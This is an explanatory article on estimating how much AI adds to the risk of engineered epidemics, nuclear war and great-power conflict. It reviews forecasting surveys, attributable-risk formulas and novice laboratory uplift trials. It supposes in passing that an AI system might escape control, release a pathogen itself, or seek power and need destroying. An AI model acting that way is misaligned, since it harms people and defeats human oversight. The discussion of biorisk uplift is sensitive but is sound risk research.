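# Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, engineered epidemics and great-power conflict

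## Hazards, risk factors and the ways AI can act on other dangers

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. An AI system may do the damage itself, by acting against the people who are supposed to control it. AI may also make an existing danger worse, for instance by helping a terrorist build a biological weapon or by unsettling relations between nuclear-armed states. Writers on extreme AI risks have mostly discussed systems that do the damage themselves. A smaller and newer body of work tries to estimate how much AI adds to the probability of epidemics, nuclear war and war between great powers.

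A science graduate who wants to kill a large number of people but has never worked with viruses might cause an epidemic with an AI system's help. The system could explain how to make a virus as complex as influenza, suggest what to change when experiments fail, and help plan the release. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on turning AI test results into risk estimates, gives figures for a similar case. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make such a virus by 10 percentage points, and also let them draw up dangerous attack plans, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

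This epidemic ought to appear on a list of biological risks, because the virus caused the deaths, and also on a list of AI risks, because the attacker would probably have failed without the AI system. Anyone who adds up the two lists will count the same deaths twice.

A hazard is the immediate source of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear exchange, a pathogen, or an AI system acting on its own. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely by acting on one or more hazards. In the graduate's case, the virus is the hazard and AI is the risk factor.

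### Where the distinction comes from

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave "risk factor" its present use in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers to humanity's long-term future. He borrowed partly from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease.

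Ord's leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord observed that people usually divide existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) into separate categories, such as asteroids and climate change. Ord instead asked how far the total risk would fall if great-power war were ruled out for the coming century. Humanity might well survive such a war, but a century without the threat of it would see more cooperation and fewer new weapons, and Ord guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that lowers that probability a "security factor".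 The idea applies just as well to smaller catastrophes, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

Disaster researchers had a related scheme before Ord wrote. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that dates back to a conference in 2016, carried it over to existential risk and wrote it as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In the formula risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure, the hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is any weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, becomes a disaster only where buildings and institutions are in an earthquake zone and cannot withstand the shaking. The formula is meant to show that a risk can grow while the hazard stays the same, not to be filled in with numbers.

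AI can affect more than one term in that product. A system that helps someone design a virus makes the hazard more frequent. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods about vaccines make a population less able to defend itself, without changing the virus. Ord's definition covers both kinds of effect.

### Three routes from AI to other catastrophes

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's term "risk factor" to AI. It argues that AI systems need not reach human-level intelligence to raise existential risk, and it includes a diagram of the causal paths from existing AI to nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. Researchers have since tried to measure three of the paths described in this paper and elsewhere.

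AI may help people who want to cause an epidemic. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools such as the internet. If a search engine and a textbook would have worked equally well, the AI system provided no uplift. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen still called this route speculative, and the only early sign they could cite was AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. They added that rivalry between states could push governments as well as terrorists towards biological weapons.

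AI may also change nuclear decisions. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. Liu and colleagues warn that AI-assisted surveillance could expose weapons that a state had believed safe, and a government that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to use it early. There is little margin for error even without AI. Liu and colleagues describe a United States system in which a central authority decides on launch, missiles are kept ready to launch on warning of an attack, and the warning systems can fail. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a state may find a first strike more tempting if computer intrusion lets it read its rival's secrets, or if it can hide its own much better than before.

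The remaining route is war between major powers. Belief in an AI arms race can do harm whether or not it is accurate. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, governments that think they are racing may cooperate less, neglect safety and fund autonomous weapons, and the resulting tension raises the chance of armed conflict. War would then give states a motive to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons. AI is therefore two steps removed from the deaths on this route, and each step involves a political decision, so any numerical estimate of its contribution is hard to defend. This route may still matter most. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, relations between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk, although they call any ranking drawn from the diagram speculative at best.

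All of these effects can also reduce risk. Liu and colleagues note that the surveillance that threatens hidden missiles could also help catch someone engineering a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out such benefits, so their diagram shows how AI could raise risk, but not whether it does so on balance. An estimate of how much risk AI adds has to account for both the increases and the reductions.

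AI can also be a hazard in its own right, if a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and people fail to stop it. This could happen without a terrorist or a panicking government. Much of the research on this danger concerns alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match human ones. Even a perfect solution to that problem would do little about a human attacker with an obedient AI assistant. The two kinds of danger are connected, because if an arms race leads developers to cut corners, the current AI industry is a risk factor for a future AI hazard.

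### Is the line worth drawing?

One objection is that "immediate" is a matter of degree. A nuclear war kills with blast and fire, then perhaps with famine as smoke cools the climate, and it would leave the survivors more vulnerable to later disasters. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers of Ord's book, cites nuclear war as both a risk and a risk factor. An engineered pandemic could likewise lead to famine and war. If an AI system escaped control, it might use a pathogen as its weapon, and then either the pathogen or the AI system could be considered the hazard.

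Analysts apply the label "hazard" differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, acknowledges that distinguishing hazards from other sources of risk is somewhat subjective. For a biological attack, Chin calls the AI model's capability the hazard, the release of the biological agent the event, and the deaths the consequence. This suits AI companies, which test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The usage above instead treats the pathogen as the hazard, and neither usage is wrong.

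Calculating how much something adds to total risk does not require distinguishing hazards from risk factors either. Ord pointed out in the interview that one can ask how much the total risk would fall without an asteroid, a war or anything else, and compare the answers directly.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, but the line still helps an analyst decide whom to ask and what might help. For the graduate's epidemic, virologists know how hard the laboratory work is, public-health officials know how fast an outbreak would spread, and AI developers know what their systems will and will not explain. There are also remedies on both sides of the line. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Under that assumption, their median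 estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies had added safeguards against misuse and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

Several ways to reduce the risk of engineered epidemics don't involve changing AI systems. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends screening every order of synthetic genetic material more than 50 units long, licensing sensitive laboratory equipment and detecting outbreaks early. There is no comparable list for an AI system that acts on its own. *A Critique of The Precipice* argues that biological risk is fairly well understood and the remaining work is mostly engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how a disaster from misaligned AI would unfold.

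A poor choice of categories can also do harm. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers who look only for hazards will overlook remedies that make societies more resilient. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* similarly warns against handling weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately. Categories can also leave scenarios out of a forecast. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams noticed that experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave higher overall estimates of biological catastrophe than superforecasters did, while the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular pathways such as laboratory leaks and attacks. One explanation Williams considers is that the experts had in mind an AI system that releases a pathogen itself, which the questions about "state" and "non-state" attackers would not have covered.

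Ord had a different worry, that the concept of a risk factor is too easy to apply. Almost everything affects total risk somehow, even better schools, so people may relabel whatever they already wanted to work on as a way to save humanity. Because AI is such a general technology, work on it is easy to relabel this way. Calling AI a risk factor means little unless someone also says how much it contributes, to which hazard, and compared with what.

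### Reading the numbers

Many of the estimates are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of the other event gives the probability that both happen. For example, Ord put the chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future, if it does, at 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%, his estimate for AI as a hazard. Splitting the estimate this way lets a reader who disputes the 10% identify which part they disagree with.

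In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert gave a 0.3% probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The figure rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 0.3% baseline includes the effect of whatever AI the experts expected to exist by 2028, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI.

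The probability rose by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%. It is also correct to say that it became five times as large or grew by 400%. It would be wrong to write that the risk "rose by 1.2%", because 1.2% of 0.3% is next to nothing. The choice of wording matters when the baseline is small, because "five times" sounds more alarming than "1.2 points".

An annual probability also differs from a cumulative one, which covers a whole period. If the annual probability *p* is constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Williams reports that teams of forecasters in the 2022 tournament used history to estimate the annual probability of a natural epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their most common estimates were 0.3% to 0.35%, which several teams calculated would come to roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. Most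 forecasters then gave a much lower figure, chiefly because they expected modern medicine to make such epidemics less frequent than in the past.

Every such number also depends on a catastrophe threshold, the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe. There is no standard threshold, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. Chin speaks of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world order, the 2025 epidemic study used 100,000 deaths, and the 2022 tournament defined "catastrophe" as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

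The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Those in the tournament had earned the label in a 2015 study or placed near the top of later contests run by the company Good Judgment. Their record covers predictions up to two years ahead, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and nobody yet knows whether they can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

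The median answers on engineered pathogens, as Williams gives them, show how much the threshold matters:

| What an engineered pathogen does | Superforecasters | Experts on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

From the top row to the bottom, the superforecasters' probability falls 400-fold and the experts' only about tenfold. The experts' probability is about two and a half times the superforecasters' at the lowest threshold of harm and 100 times at the highest, so the size of the disagreement depends on the threshold. The lower two rows come from a separate survey, because the organisers did not want participants to write out and discuss ways of killing so many people. Only seven experts on biological risk completed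 that survey's final round.

The experts' 3% for a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity is compatible with the 1.5% from the 2025 study, but the ratio between them isn't useful because they measure different risks over different periods. The 3% covers the decades to 2100 and requires roughly 800 million deaths. The 1.5% covers only the year 2028, requires 100,000 deaths, and assumes that AI has passed a particular test. If the 1.5% held in every year from 2028 to 2100, the cumulative probability would be about 67%.

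## Calculating the risk that AI adds

The simplest way to measure a risk factor is to imagine the world without it, as Ord did for great-power war. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put total existential risk over the coming century at one in six, so the tenth of it that he blamed on such a war comes to one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. As a formula:

contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

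We can also estimate how much the risk would rise if a factor got worse, by subtracting the current risk from the risk at the factor's worst plausible level. This matters for AI because its abilities are still growing. In the example of the science graduates, the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase of 0.85 percentage points. That increase does not include whatever AI has already added to the 0.15%.

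How much risk a factor adds depends heavily on the size of the hazard it acts on, so greatly multiplying a tiny hazard can matter far less than slightly increasing a large one. Ord illustrated this with rough numbers for climate change. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make extinction by a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk of such an extinction at only one in 10,000 per century, so the warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. Now suppose that ordinary warming strains international relations enough to make the risk from AI a tenth higher than it would otherwise be. If the risk from AI is 10%, the strain accounts for about 0.9 points of it, some 200 times as much.

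Contributions measured this way may not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap, and once one has been removed, removing the next lowers the risk by less.

### Differences, ratios and shares

Most studies of AI and epidemics do not ask about total risk. They ask for one overall forecast and one conditional forecast, and two formulas compare the pair:

risk difference = conditional probability − baseline probability

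relative risk = conditional probability ÷ baseline probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, so the risk difference is 1.2 percentage points and the relative risk is 5. Neither figure measures how much of the 0.3% is due to AI, because neither includes the probability that AI would match the virologists. If that probability was close to zero, AI that capable accounts for almost none of the 0.3%.

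McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) faced the same issue in *Conditional Trees* when they looked for events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They ranked events by "value of information", which depends on both how far an event would move a forecast and how likely the event is. An event that would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

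The attributable share, the fraction of a risk that would vanish without the factor, also needs the probability of the condition. Four letters are enough to work it out:

- *u* is the overall forecast of the catastrophe
- *p* is the probability that the condition holds
- *c* is the probability of the catastrophe if the condition holds
- *d* is the probability of the catastrophe if it does not

The law of total probability says that the overall forecast is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each case is:

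*u* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The experts put *u* at 0.3% and *c* at 1.5%. If *p* was 10%, the cases in which AI passes the test contribute 10% of 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points, which is half of the overall forecast. The other 0.15 points come from the 90% of cases in which AI does not pass, so *d* is 0.15% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17%. If AI were certain not to pass, the risk would fall from 0.3% to 0.17%, so the attributable share is 44%. This is slightly less than half because some of the epidemics in the cases where AI passes would have happened anyway.

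The general formula follows in two steps. Write *r* for the relative risk measured against the overall forecast, so that *c* = *ru*. Solving the equation above for *d* gives *d* = *u*(1 − *pr*)/(1 − *p*), and therefore:

attributable share = (*u* − *d*)/*u* = *p*(*r* − 1)/(1 − *p*)

Epidemiologists have a formula for the same quantity that looks different. They can usually observe smokers and non-smokers separately, so they divide the risk among the exposed by the risk among the unexposed. In the letters used here, that ratio is *R* = *c*/*d*, and:

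attributable share = *p*(*R* − 1)/(1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

In the example, *R* is 1.5 ÷ 0.17, or about 9, and the answer is again 44%. The two formulas agree as long as each is used with its own ratio. Putting the forecasters' 5 into the epidemiologists' formula gives 29%, and putting the epidemiologists' 9 into the forecasters' formula gives 89%. The ratios are easy to confuse because both are called relative risk, and forecasting studies tend to report the ratio to the overall forecast. McCaslin and colleagues, for instance, multiplied their experts' average forecast of AI-caused extinction, 17%, by the average relative risk for each event, so a relative risk of 2 would turn 17% into 34%.

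The 10% for *p* was an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. With the same 0.3% and 1.5%, the attributable share is 21% if *p* is 5%, 71% if *p* is 15%, and reaches 100% if *p* is 20%.

### When the numbers cannot all be right

It is no accident that the share reaches 100% there. The epidemics that happen when the condition holds are only some of all the epidemics, so *pc* cannot be larger than *u*. Dividing both sides by *c* gives a quick test of whether a set of forecasts is coherent:

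*p* ≤ *u*/*c*

An expert who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes the test at 1.5%, can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of passing. A 30% chance would contradict the other two estimates, because the cases where AI passes would alone produce a risk of 0.45%, and the risk in the remaining cases would have to be negative. An expert who gives exactly 20% is implying that no such epidemic will happen unless AI passes.

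The test applies to one person's forecasts and can mislead when applied to a group's medians. For example, one expert might give an overall forecast of 0.1%, a conditional forecast of 1.5% and a 5% chance that the condition holds. Two others might expect the condition to make no difference, with one answering 0.3%, 0.3% and 80% and the other 2%, 2% and 50%. Each expert's forecasts are coherent, but the group's medians are 0.3%, 1.5% and 50%, which fail the test badly. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own results, where the average of individual updates can look quite different from the average of a measure calculated for each person.

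An overall forecast should also change once the condition comes true. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey, most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, which is consistent with a probability well below the 20% limit. Then the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them. An expert who still believed the 1.5% conditional forecast would now have to adopt it as the overall forecast. Staying at 0.3% would be coherent only if the expert lowered the conditional forecast, perhaps because the test measured less than it seemed to.

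At that point the overall and conditional forecasts are equal, so the relative risk drops to 1 and the formula for the attributable share gives zero divided by zero. AI still contributes to the risk, but its contribution is now part of the baseline.

### Which world to compare with

Three baselines are in common use: a world without AI, the world as forecasters now expect it, and a world with the same AI plus safeguards. Here is the institute's 1.25%, the annual risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, against each baseline, with an invented figure for the world without AI because the experts did not supply one:

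| Baseline | Annual risk in the baseline | Risk difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (invented figure) | 0.2% | 1.05 points | 6.3 times |
| The experts' overall forecast for 2028 | 0.3% | 0.95 points | 4.2 times |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.85 points | 3.1 times |

To estimate how much AI contributes altogether, the right baseline is one without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make "negligible or no use of AI" and measures uplift from there. One advantage of such a baseline is that it can be partly checked against history. The paper notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how large the risk can have been.

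But a no-AI baseline for 2028 has to include the biotechnology that would have spread by then anyway. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given almost four years after his book came out, that new biotechnology techniques were already spreading quickly to people with fewer skills and more basic laboratories. Language models push that process further and faster. An analyst who freezes the baseline at its 2020 level will blame AI for changes that had other causes.

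The overall forecast is a suitable baseline for a narrower question, such as whether a company should release a new model. Attackers can already use the older models, so the company needs to know what the new one adds. But the baseline rises with every release, so ten models in a row could each add a little risk and look acceptable beside the one before, while the total risk grew large.

Comparing AI with and without safeguards shows how much a policy could reduce the risk. But not all of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% comes from safer AI, because one of the two measures was a law on screening orders of synthetic genetic material, which would also stop some attackers who had never used an AI system.

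### Learning that something is true and making it true

A forecast can change because the world changed or because someone learned something about it. Ord gives an example of each from climate change. Efforts to cut emissions reduced the danger by putting the world on a lower emissions path than it would otherwise have taken. Over the same years, climate scientists narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, though the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed.

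Conditional forecasts about AI have the same ambiguity. "The risk is 1.5% if AI passes the test" may mean that forecasters would put the risk at 1.5% on learning that AI had passed, or that giving AI the ability being tested would raise the risk to 1.5%. Regulators want to know the effect of the ability, but a survey that simply asks people to suppose that something has happened measures what they would believe on learning of it.

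The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Here the condition is evidence of the risk but does not cause it, because publishing a trial result does not teach anyone to make a virus. Cancelling the trial would leave the risk unchanged and deprive forecasters of that evidence.

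More often the condition does some harm of its own and is also a sign of something else. Suppose that a boom in cheap automated laboratories is as likely as not. The boom would produce a flood of data for training AI, and it would also make viruses easier to produce with or without AI. Some invented numbers:

| | Boom | No boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes the virology test | 80% | 20% |
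| Annual epidemic risk if AI does not pass | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Annual epidemic risk if AI passes | 1.1% | 0.2% |

AI's ability adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk in either column. A forecaster who doesn't know whether there is a boom, and hears that AI has passed, will put the chance of a boom at 80% and the epidemic risk at 0.92%. If the forecaster hears instead that AI has failed, they will put the epidemic risk at 0.28%. The difference is 0.64 points, more than six times what AI's ability adds. The formula for the attributable share gives 53%. Yet if a regulator stopped AI from acquiring the ability and the laboratories carried on as before, the risk would fall only from 0.6% to 0.55%, or by about 8%.

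The error can also go in the opposite direction. McCaslin and colleagues asked about an incident, by 2050, in which developers have to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI system at a cost of more than $5 million. News of the incident might well make people more worried about extinction, since it would show that such systems exist, but the incident itself might make extinction less likely if it frightened governments into acting.

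Ord has described his own measure in both ways. In *The Precipice* he asked readers how much existential risk would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not go to war. In the interview he imagined pressing a button that made war impossible. Knowing that a century will pass without such a war is also a reason to expect more cooperation in other respects, which would account for some of the drop in risk. The button version therefore gives a better estimate of what preventing war would achieve. A survey about AI could similarly ask experts to suppose that developers had removed a particular ability from their models and that everything else about the year was as they expected.

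### Subtracting the good that AI does

The calculations so far include only the harm from AI. AI may also help to detect outbreaks, design vaccines or recognise a false alarm in a missile warning system. Subtracting these benefits from the gross estimate gives a net estimate.

AI could bring large benefits to biology. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold system has since been used to publish 200 million. He sees no direct effect on existential risk from that alone. He is more excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and could reveal a new pathogen by its rapid growth before anyone has symptoms. AI that helped to detect that growth would reduce the risk. So would AI that sped up vaccine design, although several Covid vaccines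 were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

Conditional forecasts are, in principle, net estimates. An expert who answers 1.5% is supposed to have considered everything that an AI system so good at virology would do, including helping vaccine designers. It is harder to know whether experts do this, particularly when the question is about attackers. A model that follows an attacker step by step produces a gross estimate unless someone adds defenders to it.

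Some analysts find the net effect of tension between great powers too uncertain to estimate. Such tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up weapons development, but according to *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), it may also encourage defensive technology and leave countries with more varied policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake. Unable to tell which side was larger, poppinfresh left this pathway out of the numerical model. That is honest, but it has the same effect on the total as setting the pathway to zero, and readers can easily forget that something is missing.

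Another approach is to calculate how large the benefits would have to be to outweigh the added risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for science in general. Speeding up science by a year adds a year of exposure to dangerous technologies. To offset that, the faster science would also have to permanently lower the annual risk of extinction by about 2% of its existing level. The same kind of break-even calculation can be done for AI, but it would need its own estimate in place of the 2%.

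Suppose that without AI there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone releases a pathogen able to spread widely, and that 40% of such releases would kill more than 100,000 people. The annual risk of an epidemic that deadly is then 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance of a release and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 0.4%, so AI's gross contribution is 0.2 percentage points. If AI also improves the response, so that only 30% of releases become that deadly, the risk is 0.3% and the net contribution is 0.1 points. AI would add no net risk if it reduced that share to 20%.

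Whether AI raises or lowers the risk can depend on which deaths the analyst counts. Better vaccines and earlier detection work against natural epidemics too. If the annual chance of a natural epidemic on this scale were 2%, and AI also cut that by a quarter, the combined risk from natural and human-caused epidemics would fall from about 2.2% to about 1.8%, even though AI had made human-caused epidemics more likely. If the analyst counted only epidemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity, AI could easily raise the combined risk, because natural epidemics that severe are much rarer and better medicine would have fewer of them to prevent.

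## Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, then the largest study of expert views on whether language models might help people make biological weapons. Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters answered it between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks, a consortium of engineering biologists, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist, so the results may not reflect the views of biologists in general.

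Each participant first gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then described thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a new ability, and asked how each would change that probability. The median expert's 1.5% forecast assumed that AI matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test. Some of the other abilities had about the same effect. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, although experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about engineered pathogens in the 2022 tournament.

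Participants had to suppose that AI reached this level in the first quarter of 2026, almost two years before the period they were forecasting. AI would presumably keep improving in the meantime. The 1.5% is therefore an estimate of the risk in a world where AI is progressing quickly, and only partly of the effect of a single high-scoring model.

The experts also seem not to have treated the conditions as precise quantities. They gave 1.25% if AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but 1.5% if AI gets a high score on the virology test, even though a test score is only indirect evidence that anyone can make a virus. They may have taken a high score as a sign of much broader progress, or any alarming ability may have moved their forecasts to between 1% and 2%.

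The institute also asked how much two safeguards would help if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The first would require companies to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that outsiders cannot download and alter them, and to protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Under the second, major economies would adopt the law on screening orders of synthetic genetic material. With both safeguards in place, the forecast risk fell close to the baseline in either case. In the 50% case, it fell to 0.4%, which undoes about nine-tenths of the increase.

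Those safeguards did not exist when the survey came out. TIME noted in its coverage that sellers of genetic material had no legal duty to screen what they made. A month after the survey, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both scored above the average human baseline of 40% on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. OpenAI's o3 scored higher still, so a rule confined to the most advanced models might not have covered these two.

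### A condition that AI had already met

o3 matched the virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute had compared o3 with the best of five teams. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that o3 did better than 94% of individual virology experts. AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

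TIME drew the natural conclusion that human-caused pandemics might now be five times more likely than a year earlier. This assumes that the experts would stand by their conditional forecast once its condition was met, and that an AI passing the test makes a practical difference to people who want to make a virus.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* had already given some reason to be careful about what the score meant. It reports results on a test in which models must work out how to repair a faulty laboratory procedure. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates take the same test, and every model scored below their median of 42%. An AI system could therefore match or beat experts on one troubleshooting test while falling short on another.

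### What novices could do with AI in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

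The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew what to produce but received no instructions for doing so, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. Three core tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that scientists generally consider this virus simpler to build than influenza.

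Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate and also with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

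AI may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks (three core tasks, a warm-up and an extra one) and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. A fivefold improvement lies well outside both intervals.

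The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants could do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask friends for help, and use AI systems released since the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

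To explain why models that could match a team of virologists did so little for beginners, Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some of the necessary skill is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. People with access to AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

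The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 in 56) to as high as 41% (12 in 29). This matters for forecasting because a better chatbot will not remove a lack of hands-on skill, but newer models can and do give better advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back,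 and they cope better with badly written questions.

AI has already made a large difference on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 47 people with a scientific or technical background and ten from fields such as English and philosophy worked on eight sets of biology problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with carrying out experiments.

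### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results of the trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, 30 were experts on biosecurity and 17 were virologists. Nearly everyone was too optimistic about beginners, or too pessimistic, depending on how one feels about amateurs making viruses:

| Share of participants completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
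|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but they expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling the tasks. The virologists greatly overestimated what beginners can do but may have judged better how much AI adds, though it is hard to be sure with only 17 virologists.

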